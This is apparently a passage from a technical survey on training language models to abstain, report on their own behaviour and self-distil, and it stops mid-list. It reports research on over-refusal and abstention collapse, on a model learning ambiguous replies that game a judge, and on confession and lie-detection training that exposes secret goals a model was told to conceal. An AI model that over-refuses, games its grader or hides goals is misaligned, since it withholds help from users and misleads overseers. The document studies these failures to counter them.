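Anyone implementing CRaFT has to correct its printed formula. The paper defines the change in correctness as the new correctness minus the old *certainty*, and prints the same expression for the change in certainty. This looks like a misprint. An appendix defines the change as accuracy after rehearsal minus accuracy before, and the selection algorithm makes sense only on that reading:

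- Δμ = correctness after rehearsal − correctness before
- Δσ = certainty after rehearsal − certainty before

The multiple-choice case confirms this. The paper gives the range of certainty in that case as −log 4 to 0. Subtracting a value in that range from a probability can't give a negative result, so under the printed formula no question would ever enter the "I don't know" pool.

The algorithm requires correctness to fall, which is impossible if the model already gets none of its ten answers right. Read literally, this rule discards the questions the model most clearly cannot answer. A figure caption in the same paper gives a different rule, which excludes only questions whose correctness rises and so would keep these questions. That rule seems more sensible for sampled answers.

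### One question through the procedure

In the example of the river at Zaragoza, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the ten sampled answers are Tagus, Ebro, Duero, Tagus, Guadalquivir, Ebro, Tagus, Duero, Jalón and Guadalquivir. Only the two Ebro answers are correct, so μ = 0.2 and the ordinary procedure sets the target to "I don't know". Certainty is low because the model named five different rivers.

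After the rehearsal, the model names the Ebro four times in ten. The ordinary rule would still label the question "I don't know", because 0.4 is below the threshold. But Δμ is +0.2, so CRaFT drops the question before that label becomes wrong, and the model trains on neither answer. If the model had named the Ebro only once in ten, Δμ would be −0.1 and the question would stay in the "I don't know" pool.

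Ten samples are few for this purpose. Even if the rehearsal left the model's true success rate at 20%, a second set of ten would contain three or more right answers 32% of the time. Mistakenly keeping a question is worse than mistakenly dropping one, because a kept question's label may become outdated during the real run, while a trainer with tens of thousands of questions loses little by dropping one.

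### Whether the repair reduces over-refusal

Zhu and colleagues score the results with a measure they call the Truthful Helpfulness Score. It simplifies to:

score = % correct − % wrong × (starting % correct / starting % wrong)

An untrained model scores zero. The table gives the scores on test questions from the same datasets as the training questions.

| Selection of training data | LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA |
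|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 11.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 18.8 |
| With certainty | 13.0 | 27.2 | 21.1 | 12.8 |
| With rehearsal | 11.5 | 25.0 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| With both (CRaFT) | 12.5 | 34.0 | 23.3 | 21.5 |

CRaFT beats selection by correctness alone in all four columns, although certainty by itself did slightly better than CRaFT in one column and lowered the score in another. The largest gain, to 34.0 on MMLU with LLaMA3, depended on the number of rehearsal questions. With 200 or 500 questions the score was 27.7 or 28.4, hardly above the 27.2 that certainty achieved without any rehearsal. The 34.0 is therefore weaker evidence that rehearsal helps than it first appears.

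The scores also don't show the change in over-refusal. On MMLU, LLaMA3 started with 66.8% correct and 33.1% wrong. Selection by correctness gave 63.9% correct and 21.6% wrong, with 14.5% unanswered. CRaFT gave 53.3% correct and 9.6% wrong, with 37.1% unanswered. CRaFT produced fewer correct answers and more refusals than the simpler method in all four columns.

CRaFT improved the choice of questions to refuse. About a quarter of the simpler method's answers on MMLU were wrong, while slightly more than half of the further answers that CRaFT gave up were wrong, on net, so it did much better than refusing at random. Whether giving up those answers is worthwhile depends on how much an error matters. For LLaMA3, the score counts each wrong answer as cancelling about two correct ones, because the model started with twice as many right as wrong. If a wrong answer cancels only one correct answer,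 the two methods are nearly equal, at 42.3 and 43.7.

The gains carried over poorly to Natural Questions. LLaMA3 scored 0.4 there with CRaFT and −0.1 with selection by correctness, but 5.0 with no training and only a prompt to say "I don't know" if it did not know.

### Limiting every claim to what the model knows

A single label for the whole question doesn't suit a long answer, because the model may know only eight of the ten facts in it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compare methods that instead edit the target before training, removing or replacing whatever the base model does not know. They call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. The concern is that a target full of unfamiliar facts teaches a model to produce plausible facts whether or not it knows them.

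Yang and colleagues had seen a sign of this when they fine-tuned a model on reference answers, about a quarter of which it could hardly have known. Its accuracy on 1,000 easy questions that it had previously answered correctly fell from 100% to 87.7%. When they replaced the unknown answers with refusals, it fell only to 95.9%.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They compared four ways of keeping the targets within the model's knowledge:

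- FLAME replaces the human answer to a factual prompt with the base model's own answer, and assumes that whatever the model writes, it knows.
- UNITcut keeps the human answer but removes claims to which the model gives a low probability.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the model's own answer and removes claims that Wikipedia does not support.
- Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and removes claims that the model cannot recall when asked.

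For Recall Rewrite, a stronger model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. Of the factual claims, 79.4% counted as known. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little is left. The base model answers all the questions before fine-tuning, so these labels don't change during training either.

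Becker and colleagues asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The table shows the results, and its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Training targets | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 9,800 |
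| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 |

FLAME did not help, since the model's own answers contain errors and nothing outside the model checks them. Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. UNITcut, which many trainers might prefer, removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones.

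Becker and colleagues also report that Recall Rewrite's FActScore, the average share of supported claims per answer, rose from 34.1 to 76.4. This version of the score counts a refusal as fully supported, so the 252 refusals alone contribute about 50 points. Becker and colleagues attribute the gain to a more conservative policy, not to better knowledge at equal coverage.

The most informative experiment varied how many of the factual claims in the targets the model already knew. Every version of the training data had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies when all the claims were known, 13 when half were known, and 4 when none were. Examples of refusal thus had little effect on biographies when the other targets required the model to state things it did not know. The share of supported claims was 51.8% with all claims known,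 39.5% with half known, and 39.1% with none known, so making half the claims known brought almost no benefit. The experiment did not control for answer length, which averaged 16.5 claims in the fully known version and 12.6 in the fully unknown one.

The model trained with Recall Rewrite also over-refused. In a test that mixes ordinary questions with ones about invented things, it declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But 37% of its refusals were to answerable questions, up from 32%. On a separate instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

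## Recomputing abstention rewards during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can avoid the stale labels and uncorrected refusals of the offline methods, because the model generates new answers to the training questions and the reward can depend on their quality. The simplest design, however, gives abstention the same reward regardless of how well the model can answer the question.

### A fixed reward for abstaining

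*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability q, answering has an average reward of 2q − 1, so abstaining has a higher average reward whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also tests a reward of −1 for anything except a correct answer. Abstaining then never has a higher average reward than answering, and models almost stopped abstaining.

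The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When the model could read retrieved documents, the fixed reward raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut wrong ones from 43.5% to 19.4%. Without documents, correct answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%, and wrong ones fell from 44.5% to 16.3%.

Wei and colleagues then added labels that stayed fixed during training. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct. On marked questions, abstaining earned +1 and any other response earned −1. Adding these labels lowered the CRAG score (percent correct minus percent wrong) from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. This is plausible, because a correct answer to a marked question earned −1 even if the model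 had since learned it. However, they did not test labels recomputed during training.

### Letting the sampled answers set the reward

In KARL, Gao and colleagues treat a question as solvable if the current group contains a correct answer, and set the sign of the reward for abstaining based on whether the question is solvable.

| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +1 | 0 | −1 |
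| KARL, solvable question | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| KARL, unsolvable question | Cannot occur | +1 | −1 |

Suppose a group of eight responses contains one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. Under the fixed reward, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.89, each abstention +0.38 and each wrong answer −1.13. Under KARL, the correct answer gets +2.65 and the other seven responses each get −0.38. So for this group, the fixed reward encourages abstention, while KARL discourages it.

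If the group has no correct answer, the two rewards have the same effect. GRPO rescales the rewards within the group, so with four wrong answers and four abstentions, each abstention gets +1 and each wrong answer −1 under either reward. Gao and colleagues found that, among the groups that affect abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common at the start of training, so KARL's reward alone doesn't remove the main cause of the abstention trap. With the fixed reward and batches of 64 questions, their model soon abstained on everything.

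For this reason KARL trains in two stages of equal length:

1. In the first stage, a random half of the questions earn +1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Groups without a correct answer then have equal rewards and no effect. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model keeps abstaining sometimes.
2. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

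### Results on Natural Questions

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, with eight samples per question. The last column follows from the others.

| Method | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 57% |
| Fixed reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75% |
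| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 72% |

KARL clearly beats R-Tuning, with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Compared with the fixed reward, it answers another 13% of the questions, 7.8 points correctly and 5.2 incorrectly, so it is the better choice if one wrong answer does less harm than 1.5 correct answers do good.

The tradeoff is worse on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The fixed reward gave 11.9% correct and 5.1% wrong answers, while KARL gave 26.3% and 24.2%, so most of the additional answers were wrong. KARL still does better on both models by Gao and colleagues' own reliability score, which penalizes heavy abstention.

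The fixed reward also did better in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Their Llama model, trained on CRAG, answered 43.8% of Natural Questions correctly, against 43.9% with prompting, while its wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%. The reward therefore does not always cause the loss of correct answers seen in Gao and colleagues' rerun, and the training questions and settings must matter too.

Varying the length of the first stage shows what each stage contributes:

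| Share of training in the first stage | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 18.5% |
| 50% (KARL) | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 43.9% | 32.1% | 24.0% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |

Without the first stage, the live label does little better than the fixed reward, so most of KARL's gain in accuracy comes from delaying the full pressure to abstain.

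Training can also make the model abstain too little. When all the questions in the first stage used the reward that ignores abstention, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage could not restore abstention, because the model never produced an "I don't know" to reward, and 44.5% of the final answers were wrong. Training on easy questions failed in a similar way. On questions that the starting model got right about 90% of the time, almost every group contained a correct answer, and the trained model abstained on only 0.5% of the test.

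Such a pipeline also needs a way to detect abstentions. Gao and colleagues first match fixed phrases such as "I don't know" and send only the remaining answers to a judge model. When the judge also had to recognize abstentions, the trained model learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as correct if they happened to contain the answer and as uncertain if they did not.

### How a live label can confirm itself

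As in the earlier example with groups of 16, a question can look unsolvable merely because the model rarely tries it. If a is the share of samples in which the model attempts an answer, and q the share of attempts that are correct, the chance that KARL marks the question solvable is:

1 − (1 − aq)^G

With groups of eight and q = 0.3, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is 0.94 if the model always answers, 0.73 if it answers half the time and 0.22 if it answers one time in ten. Huang and colleagues give the formula for their method, REIN, but these numbers are an illustration and not results from the paper.

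The label's effect on training also depends on the advantages. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, with q held at 0.3, the advantages from KARL's reward push the model toward answering if it already answers at least a little over a third of the time, and toward abstaining otherwise. The model can therefore learn either to answer or to abstain on the same question, depending on how often it answers when training starts.

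When attempts are so rare that a group contains at most one, a correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65. The model then moves back toward answering only if more than half of its attempts are correct. The simplified loop in the section on convergence ignored the size of the advantages, which made this look much easier.

Small groups make the label less reliable even without this feedback. With four samples instead of eight, KARL's correct answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2%, which Gao and colleagues attribute to mislabeled solvable questions. Using sixteen samples brought no gain over eight.

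The definition of "solvable" is also generous. If one answer in eight is correct, KARL penalizes abstaining as heavily as answering wrongly, so the model loses nothing by guessing on a question it usually gets wrong.

### Two other estimates of what the model can answer

REIN uses the same test as KARL, with 16 samples. Even 16 failures out of 16 rule out only a success rate above about 17%, at 95% confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that the label was right 78.4% of the time with four samples and 89.7% with 16. On the harder MATH problems, the label's accuracy rose from 72.1% to 85.3%.

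REIN instead starts with a phase in which the prompt explicitly offers "I don't know" as a possible answer. The second phase removes that hint but keeps the reward. On solvable questions, REIN's abstention term gives −1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which favors guessing even more than KARL's term does.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate accuracy among attempted answers only:

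p̂ = correct answers / (correct answers + wrong answers)

They start from the fixed reward, let GRPO compute the advantages, and then add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. If three of four attempts are correct, each abstention's advantage falls by 0.5, and if only one is correct, it rises by 0.5. They make this change after GRPO's rescaling because when they changed the reward itself, the signal for rare correct answers weakened and average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%.

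This estimate doesn't fall on average when the model abstains more, so it removes the bias in KARL's label, but it does get noisier. If the model attempts an answer one time in ten, a group of eight samples contains no attempt 43% of the time, and a group with a single attempt can only give an estimate of 0 or 1. If every sample in a group is an abstention, TIAR makes no adjustment, so it cannot get a model that has stopped answering to start again.

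The measured gains are small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that test whether models abstain when they should, TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets by F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of needed abstentions the model made. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once. In their detailed results for Llama on six datasets, TIAR scored higher on four and lower on two, often by a few tenths of a point.

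### Why a penalty for errors can silence a model

To discourage errors, a trainer can raise the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to λ. Answering then earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, where q is the probability that the answer is correct, so a model that maximizes its score answers only if q is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and 82% for λ = 4.5. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that gradient training can instead teach the model to refuse nearly everything.

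They treat the choice to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability a, which is a smooth function of a number v inside the model. Training with a KL penalty of strength β changes v for one question in proportion to:

a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket is the average reward for answering. The last part is the pull of the KL penalty toward v₀, the starting value. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So as the model stops answering, the reward that might lead it to answer again and the penalty that should keep it near its starting point both have less and less effect.

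If every question had its own v, this would do little harm, because training would raise v for questions the model knows well and lower it for the rest. But a real model uses the same weights for every question. Suppose λ is 4.5 and the training set has four questions that the model answers with 25% accuracy for every one it answers with 95% accuracy. An answer to a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and an answer to an easy one gains 0.7. The shared update lowers v for all of them, and by the time the model has stopped answering the hard questions, the gradient on the easy ones is almost zero.

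The proof needs three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that mean accuracy is below the threshold.
- All questions share a readout with a limited range, meaning that the gate works from a bounded internal signal.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

If any one of them is missing, this collapse does not occur in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyze. Their result also depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty. The usual order lets the answer rate fall almost to zero, while the reverse order would keep it above a floor roughly proportional to β.

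The failure looks like progress on the usual training curve, because average reward rises from below zero toward zero as the model stops answering. A trainer therefore needs to track the answer rate separately, preferably on questions the model is known to answer well.

GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which can cancel the chosen penalty. When a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 9, so the effective threshold for answering moves to 50%. Discarding groups with equal rewards and sampling new ones does not fix the collapse, because it avoids wasted updates but the discarded groups still have to be sampled.

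### Tests at two sizes

Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with λ = 4.5. They built the training set to meet the first condition, with 80% hard questions (15% to 35% accuracy) and 20% easy ones (at least 90%). They required the model's first token to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly.

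On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

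A single run with the 7B model also collapsed within ten updates. It kept abstaining for about 6,000 updates, longer than most trainers would wait, and then recovered to a median answer probability of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65. The experiments go beyond the proof in one way, because the model uses all the same weights to decide whether to answer and to produce the answer, but they don't cover refusals written in free text.

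The theory has to explain why fixed rewards worked for Wei and colleagues and for Pan and colleagues. Che and colleagues point out that both used λ = 1, where GRPO's erasure of the penalty changes nothing, and that curated questions or retrieved documents may have raised accuracy above the threshold. The accuracy explanation fits Llama on CRAG with documents, where correct answers outnumbered wrong ones from the start. It fits less well for Qwen2.5-7B without documents, which began with 30.6% correct and 48.1% wrong. If the training questions were as hard as the test questions, the first condition held, yet the model still answered about a third of the questions after training with the fixed reward. Gao and colleagues' run with batches of 64 did end in complete abstention at λ = 1, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will keep answering.

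### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. At deployment, the system withholds the answer if c is below λ/(1 + λ), so changing the threshold requires no retraining.

With Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, the training score is:

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

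The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when c equals the true chance of being correct. The first term rewards correct answers, and α has to be above 1. Without the first term, a model with 30% accuracy on a question would average 0.79 by reporting 0.3, but could earn 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0. With α = 2, honest reporting averages 1.39, while deliberate failure still earns 1.

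The target for c still depends on whether the current model's answer is correct. But the model attempts every question, so low confidence does not reduce the evidence for the next update. This prevents the target from reinforcing itself the way KARL's label can.

In three runs at 1.5B, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In one run at 7B, the final values of these three measures were 98%, 94% and 0.05. The confidence in these runs came from a small linear layer that takes the model's internal state as input. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model states in words.

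## Training a model to report on its own behaviour

Most self-report labels depend only on what the model does. The confidence report in the previous section is an exception, because its target depends on an answer key.

Trainers usually ask the model whether its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which river flows through Zaragoza, with the Tagus as option A and the Ebro as option B, and the prompt adds "Hint: A". The starting model answers A with the hint and B without it, so the trainer stores the label "The response would change to B". If the model later learns to ignore such hints, it answers B both times and the stored label is false. The self-report training can cause this change, because it updates the same weights that produce the answers.

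In *Looking Inward* (2024), which began this line of work, Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second had been trained on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned the first model again to change its behaviour, and its self-predictions fit the new behaviour better than the old.

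### Training on labels from an earlier checkpoint

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether the same thing happens when every label describes the starting model. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B:

1. Sample the starting model's answers with and without the cue (the part of the prompt to remove), and write the true statement about each pair.
2. Fine-tune the model on these statements, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers.
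3. Sample the trained model's answers to held-out prompts in the same way, and write the statements that are now true.
4. Compare the model's reports with both the old and the new statements.

The loss has one term for the reports and one for the behaviour:

loss = average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

Here q is a question about the model's behaviour, e is the stored label, x is an ordinary prompt, and y is an answer to x. The model being trained gives the probabilities p, and the starting model gives p₀. The second term is the behavioural penalty, whose strength λ is 1 in the main runs.

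The penalty reduced the change in the model's behaviour but did not prevent it, so some old labels became false. Only these cases show whether the reports match the model's old behaviour or its new behaviour, because the old and new labels are the same in all the others.

| Task | Cue | Share of disagreements in which the report fit current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | A suggested answer | 79% |
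| Moral judgments of Reddit stories | A system prompt that frames the story as someone else's post | 82% |
| Harmless and harmful requests | A system prompt that gives the user a role, such as a teacher | 63% |

On the MMLU questions, the model's reports matched its current behaviour 88% of the time and its old behaviour 78.5% of the time, even though all the labels described the old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues call this "introspective coupling". The result also held for four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

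To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B was trained on that behaviour and on labels describing it. The copy matched only 78.5% of the labels, so the self-reporting model did have an advantage in describing itself.

A likely reason is that the report reuses the computation that produces the answer. To test this, the researchers copied internal activations from one prompt's run into another's and measured how the answer and the report shifted. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 in the trained model, 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, and 0.20 in the starting model. The evidence is weaker for the answer the model gives without the hint, because the correlation appeared in only one of the two directions of copying.

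### Following behaviour from other training

A model often learns other things while it learns to report. Guo, Ruis and colleagues therefore mixed in invented science questions containing meaningless terms, and trained the model on answers to them but never on reports about them. The model described its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of these questions and on 79.8% of unseen questions of the same kind. A model without the extra training predicted the new behaviour no better than chance.

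They also mixed in more ordinary material, including real chats, web text, direct refusals, and the kind of warm replies that make models more likely to agree with users. Behaviour shifted in all four combinations they tried, and each time the reports matched the new behaviour better than the old. A trainer might therefore use self-reports to notice side effects of other training without writing new labels.

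### When the coupling fails

Without the penalty, the result reverses, and reports describe the old behaviour better than the current one. During training on the MMLU task, the model gave the same answers as the starting model, both with and without the hint, on only about 54% of questions, compared with 86% under the penalty. Most of this drift occurred in the first 1,000 steps and affected the answers given with a hint. Even a penalty strength of 0.005 restored the coupling between reports and current behaviour.

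Guo, Ruis and colleagues suggest that the deciding factor is label–self agreement, the share of training labels that are true of the model at that moment. To test this, they recomputed the labels at every step and replaced a fixed share with random wrong ones. The coupling appeared when at least 70% of labels were true. At 60% or less, the reports described neither the old nor the current behaviour well. In all of these runs, the model's answers matched the starting model's only about half the time, so agreement with the labels mattered more than closeness to the starting model.

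The threshold of 0.7 may not apply to other runs. This experiment used five times the usual learning rate, because at the usual rate even many wrong labels did little harm. Its wrong labels were also random, whereas stale labels all describe the same earlier model. A model can learn to describe that earlier model consistently, so stale labels could do more harm than the same number of random errors.

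When Guo, Ruis and colleagues replaced all of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the accuracy of Qwen's reports about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but the reports still fit Qwen's current behaviour better than they fit Llama's. The trained model's behaviour matched Llama's only about 55% of the time, nearly the same as the 54% in the run without a penalty, where the coupling failed. Agreement therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the penalty may help in some other way.

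Varying the learning rate gives more direct evidence against the hypothesis. A higher rate moves the model further from the behaviour its labels describe, which should weaken the coupling if the hypothesis is right. Instead, the coupling was absent at the lowest of six rates and grew stronger as the rate rose. Guo, Ruis and colleagues report this as counter-evidence but do not explain it. Higher rates also made reports about current behaviour less accurate, though more slowly than reports about old behaviour, so the result is not a reason to raise the learning rate.

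The coupling also depends on the rank used in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Their rank limits how complex the change can be. The coupling was absent at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96 and grew through 256. Behaviour drifted at every rank, so a lack of drift does not explain its absence at low ranks.

The labels must also vary. In the refusal task, removing the role so rarely turned compliance into refusal that the model never learned to report such cases.

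### Keeping the assistant close to its labels

Another approach is to stop the behaviour from changing. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. The two share weights, so training one could change the other and leave the observer describing "an assistant that no longer exists". To prevent this, the researchers alternated observer training with distillation that moved the assistant back toward the original model.

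They tested the observer on problems such as flattery, false claims and cheating on coding tasks. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the behaviour gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 means guessing. The observer averaged 0.907, and a more capable outside model that read the same transcripts averaged 0.828. But the main tests used transcripts from the original assistant, so they show that the observer describes that assistant well, not whether it would track a change in the assistant's behaviour. It may not, because the observer used LoRA at rank 32, well below the rank at which coupling appeared in Qwen3-8B.

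Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special access to its own behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) proposes that models can learn to explain themselves better than other models can learn to explain them. The observer experiment supports this, since two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. However, in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, and each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

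This matters for old labels because a report based only on patterns in the training examples wouldn't be expected to change when the behaviour does. A trainer doesn't need to show that the model is introspecting in any deep sense, though, because a model that simulated its own answer and described it would be enough to keep labels up to date. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such simulation would also produce the results in *Looking Inward*.

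### Confessing its own mistakes or supplied ones

Self-report fine-tuning teaches a model to admit false answers. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them the model answers a factual question falsely, and in all of them it then says correctly whether its answer was true. They later gave the model a goal and told it to keep the goal secret. When they questioned it, its admissions identified the cases with a secret goal almost perfectly (F1 score of 0.98), while the original model always denied having one.

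The training worked much less well when the false answers only appeared in the conversation and the model did not also learn to produce them. Its success also depended on what the model treated as true. For questions the model consistently got wrong, admissions based on the answer key mostly failed to carry over to secret goals, while admissions based on the model's own answer worked much better.

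Teaching a model to give false answers has an obvious drawback, which Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid in a 2026 post by using mistakes GPT-4.1 already made. They asked it each question ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. One training set used the model's own wrong answers, and the other used wrong options it never chose. Both sets used the same questions and conversation format.

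| Measure | Own mistakes | Supplied mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on factual questions the starting model answered correctly | 11% | 48% |
| Extra admissions after wrong answers compared with right ones, under instructions to conceal mistakes | 5 points | 48 points |
| Rejection of wrong answers the model itself gives | 47% | 27% |
| Rejection of wrong answers it never gives | 89% | 89% |

The post gives the starting model's error rate as essentially 0% in one place and 9% in another. The test uses only questions that this model answered correctly, so the rate should be near zero, but the model may miss some on a second try if its answers vary. Depending on the true starting rate, training the model on its own mistakes added between 2 and 11 percentage points of error, far less than training on the supplied mistakes did.

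However, honesty transferred less well. When instructed to conceal mistakes, the model trained on its own mistakes did no better than the starting model. It also admitted secret goals much less often than the model trained on supplied mistakes, which scored close to perfect when asked directly.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the problem, and their results supported neither. The first was that the model treats its own mistakes as correct. In that case, training on mistakes it rarely makes should work better than training on ones it makes often, but training sets with average probabilities of 0.13 and 0.65 for the wrong answer gave almost the same result. The second was that the model learns to reject only its own answers, but it rejected other wrong answers as often as the model trained on supplied mistakes did.

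In *Spilling the Beans*, training GPT-4.1 only to give false answers reduced the accuracy of its later admissions from 99% to 72%. Li and colleagues suggest that admission training then has a larger effect because it has more to correct. If they are right, supplied mistakes transfer better partly because they do more damage, and a trainer may not be able to get the better transfer without the damage. Chaurasia and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their results come from one model and mostly from one random seed, and the concealment test used only 100 questions.

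*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak transfer in Gemma 3 models trained to recognize their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. This fits the GPT-4.1 result, though the experiment does not isolate the effect of using a model's own lies.

### When old labels are good enough

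The age of the label matters less for confessions, because a wrong answer in the conversation stays wrong even if the model changes. For reports about what the model would do, old labels are good enough if most are still true and the model's reports match its current behaviour where a label is outdated. The evidence for this comes mainly from training runs that penalized changes in behaviour and updated all the weights. Outdated "I don't know" labels are a bigger problem, because they train the behaviour itself, and a penalty for changing that behaviour would counteract that training.

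A trainer can check both conditions by relabeling a sample of held-out prompts. Suppose 60 of 500 labels have changed, so 88% are still correct. If the model's reports match the new label in 47 of those 60 cases, they are following its current behaviour, as in the MMLU experiment. If they match the old label in most of the 60, the trainer should recompute the labels, even though 88% is well above the 0.7 threshold.

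Fresh labels are still worth using when they are easy to produce, since the run with Llama's labels lost 19 points of accuracy even though the coupling remained. A new label for a multiple-choice question requires only two answers from the model. Reusing old labels saves more work when each label requires many experiments with edited prompts or a judge to read free text. However, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, so old labels may not remain useful for other kinds of self-report as they did for hints.

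## Building a teacher from the same model

A self-report label is computed by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. Self-distillation also uses two prompts. The teacher's prompt contains privileged information that the student's prompt lacks, such as a reference solution, a demonstration or an error message.

The teacher and student start with the same abilities, so the method relies on solutions being easier to use than to find. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this on ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which a model turns a user's request into a call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples on its own and 100% with a demonstration in the prompt. The perfect score isn't surprising, since the prompt contained a correct answer, but they also read 50 of the reasoning traces and found them all valid.

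In an early version of this idea, *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello et al., 2018) trained new networks on the outputs of a teacher with the same architecture, and the students often did better than the teacher. Those students started from fresh weights and saw the same inputs as the teacher. Context distillation, studied in *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), gives the teacher and student different prompts. A model answers with helpful instructions or examples in its prompt, then trains on those answers with the instructions or examples removed. The newer methods train on text that the student generates, so the teacher's targets can address the student's own mistakes.

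### One training step

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). Each step works as follows:

1. The student reads a mathematics problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
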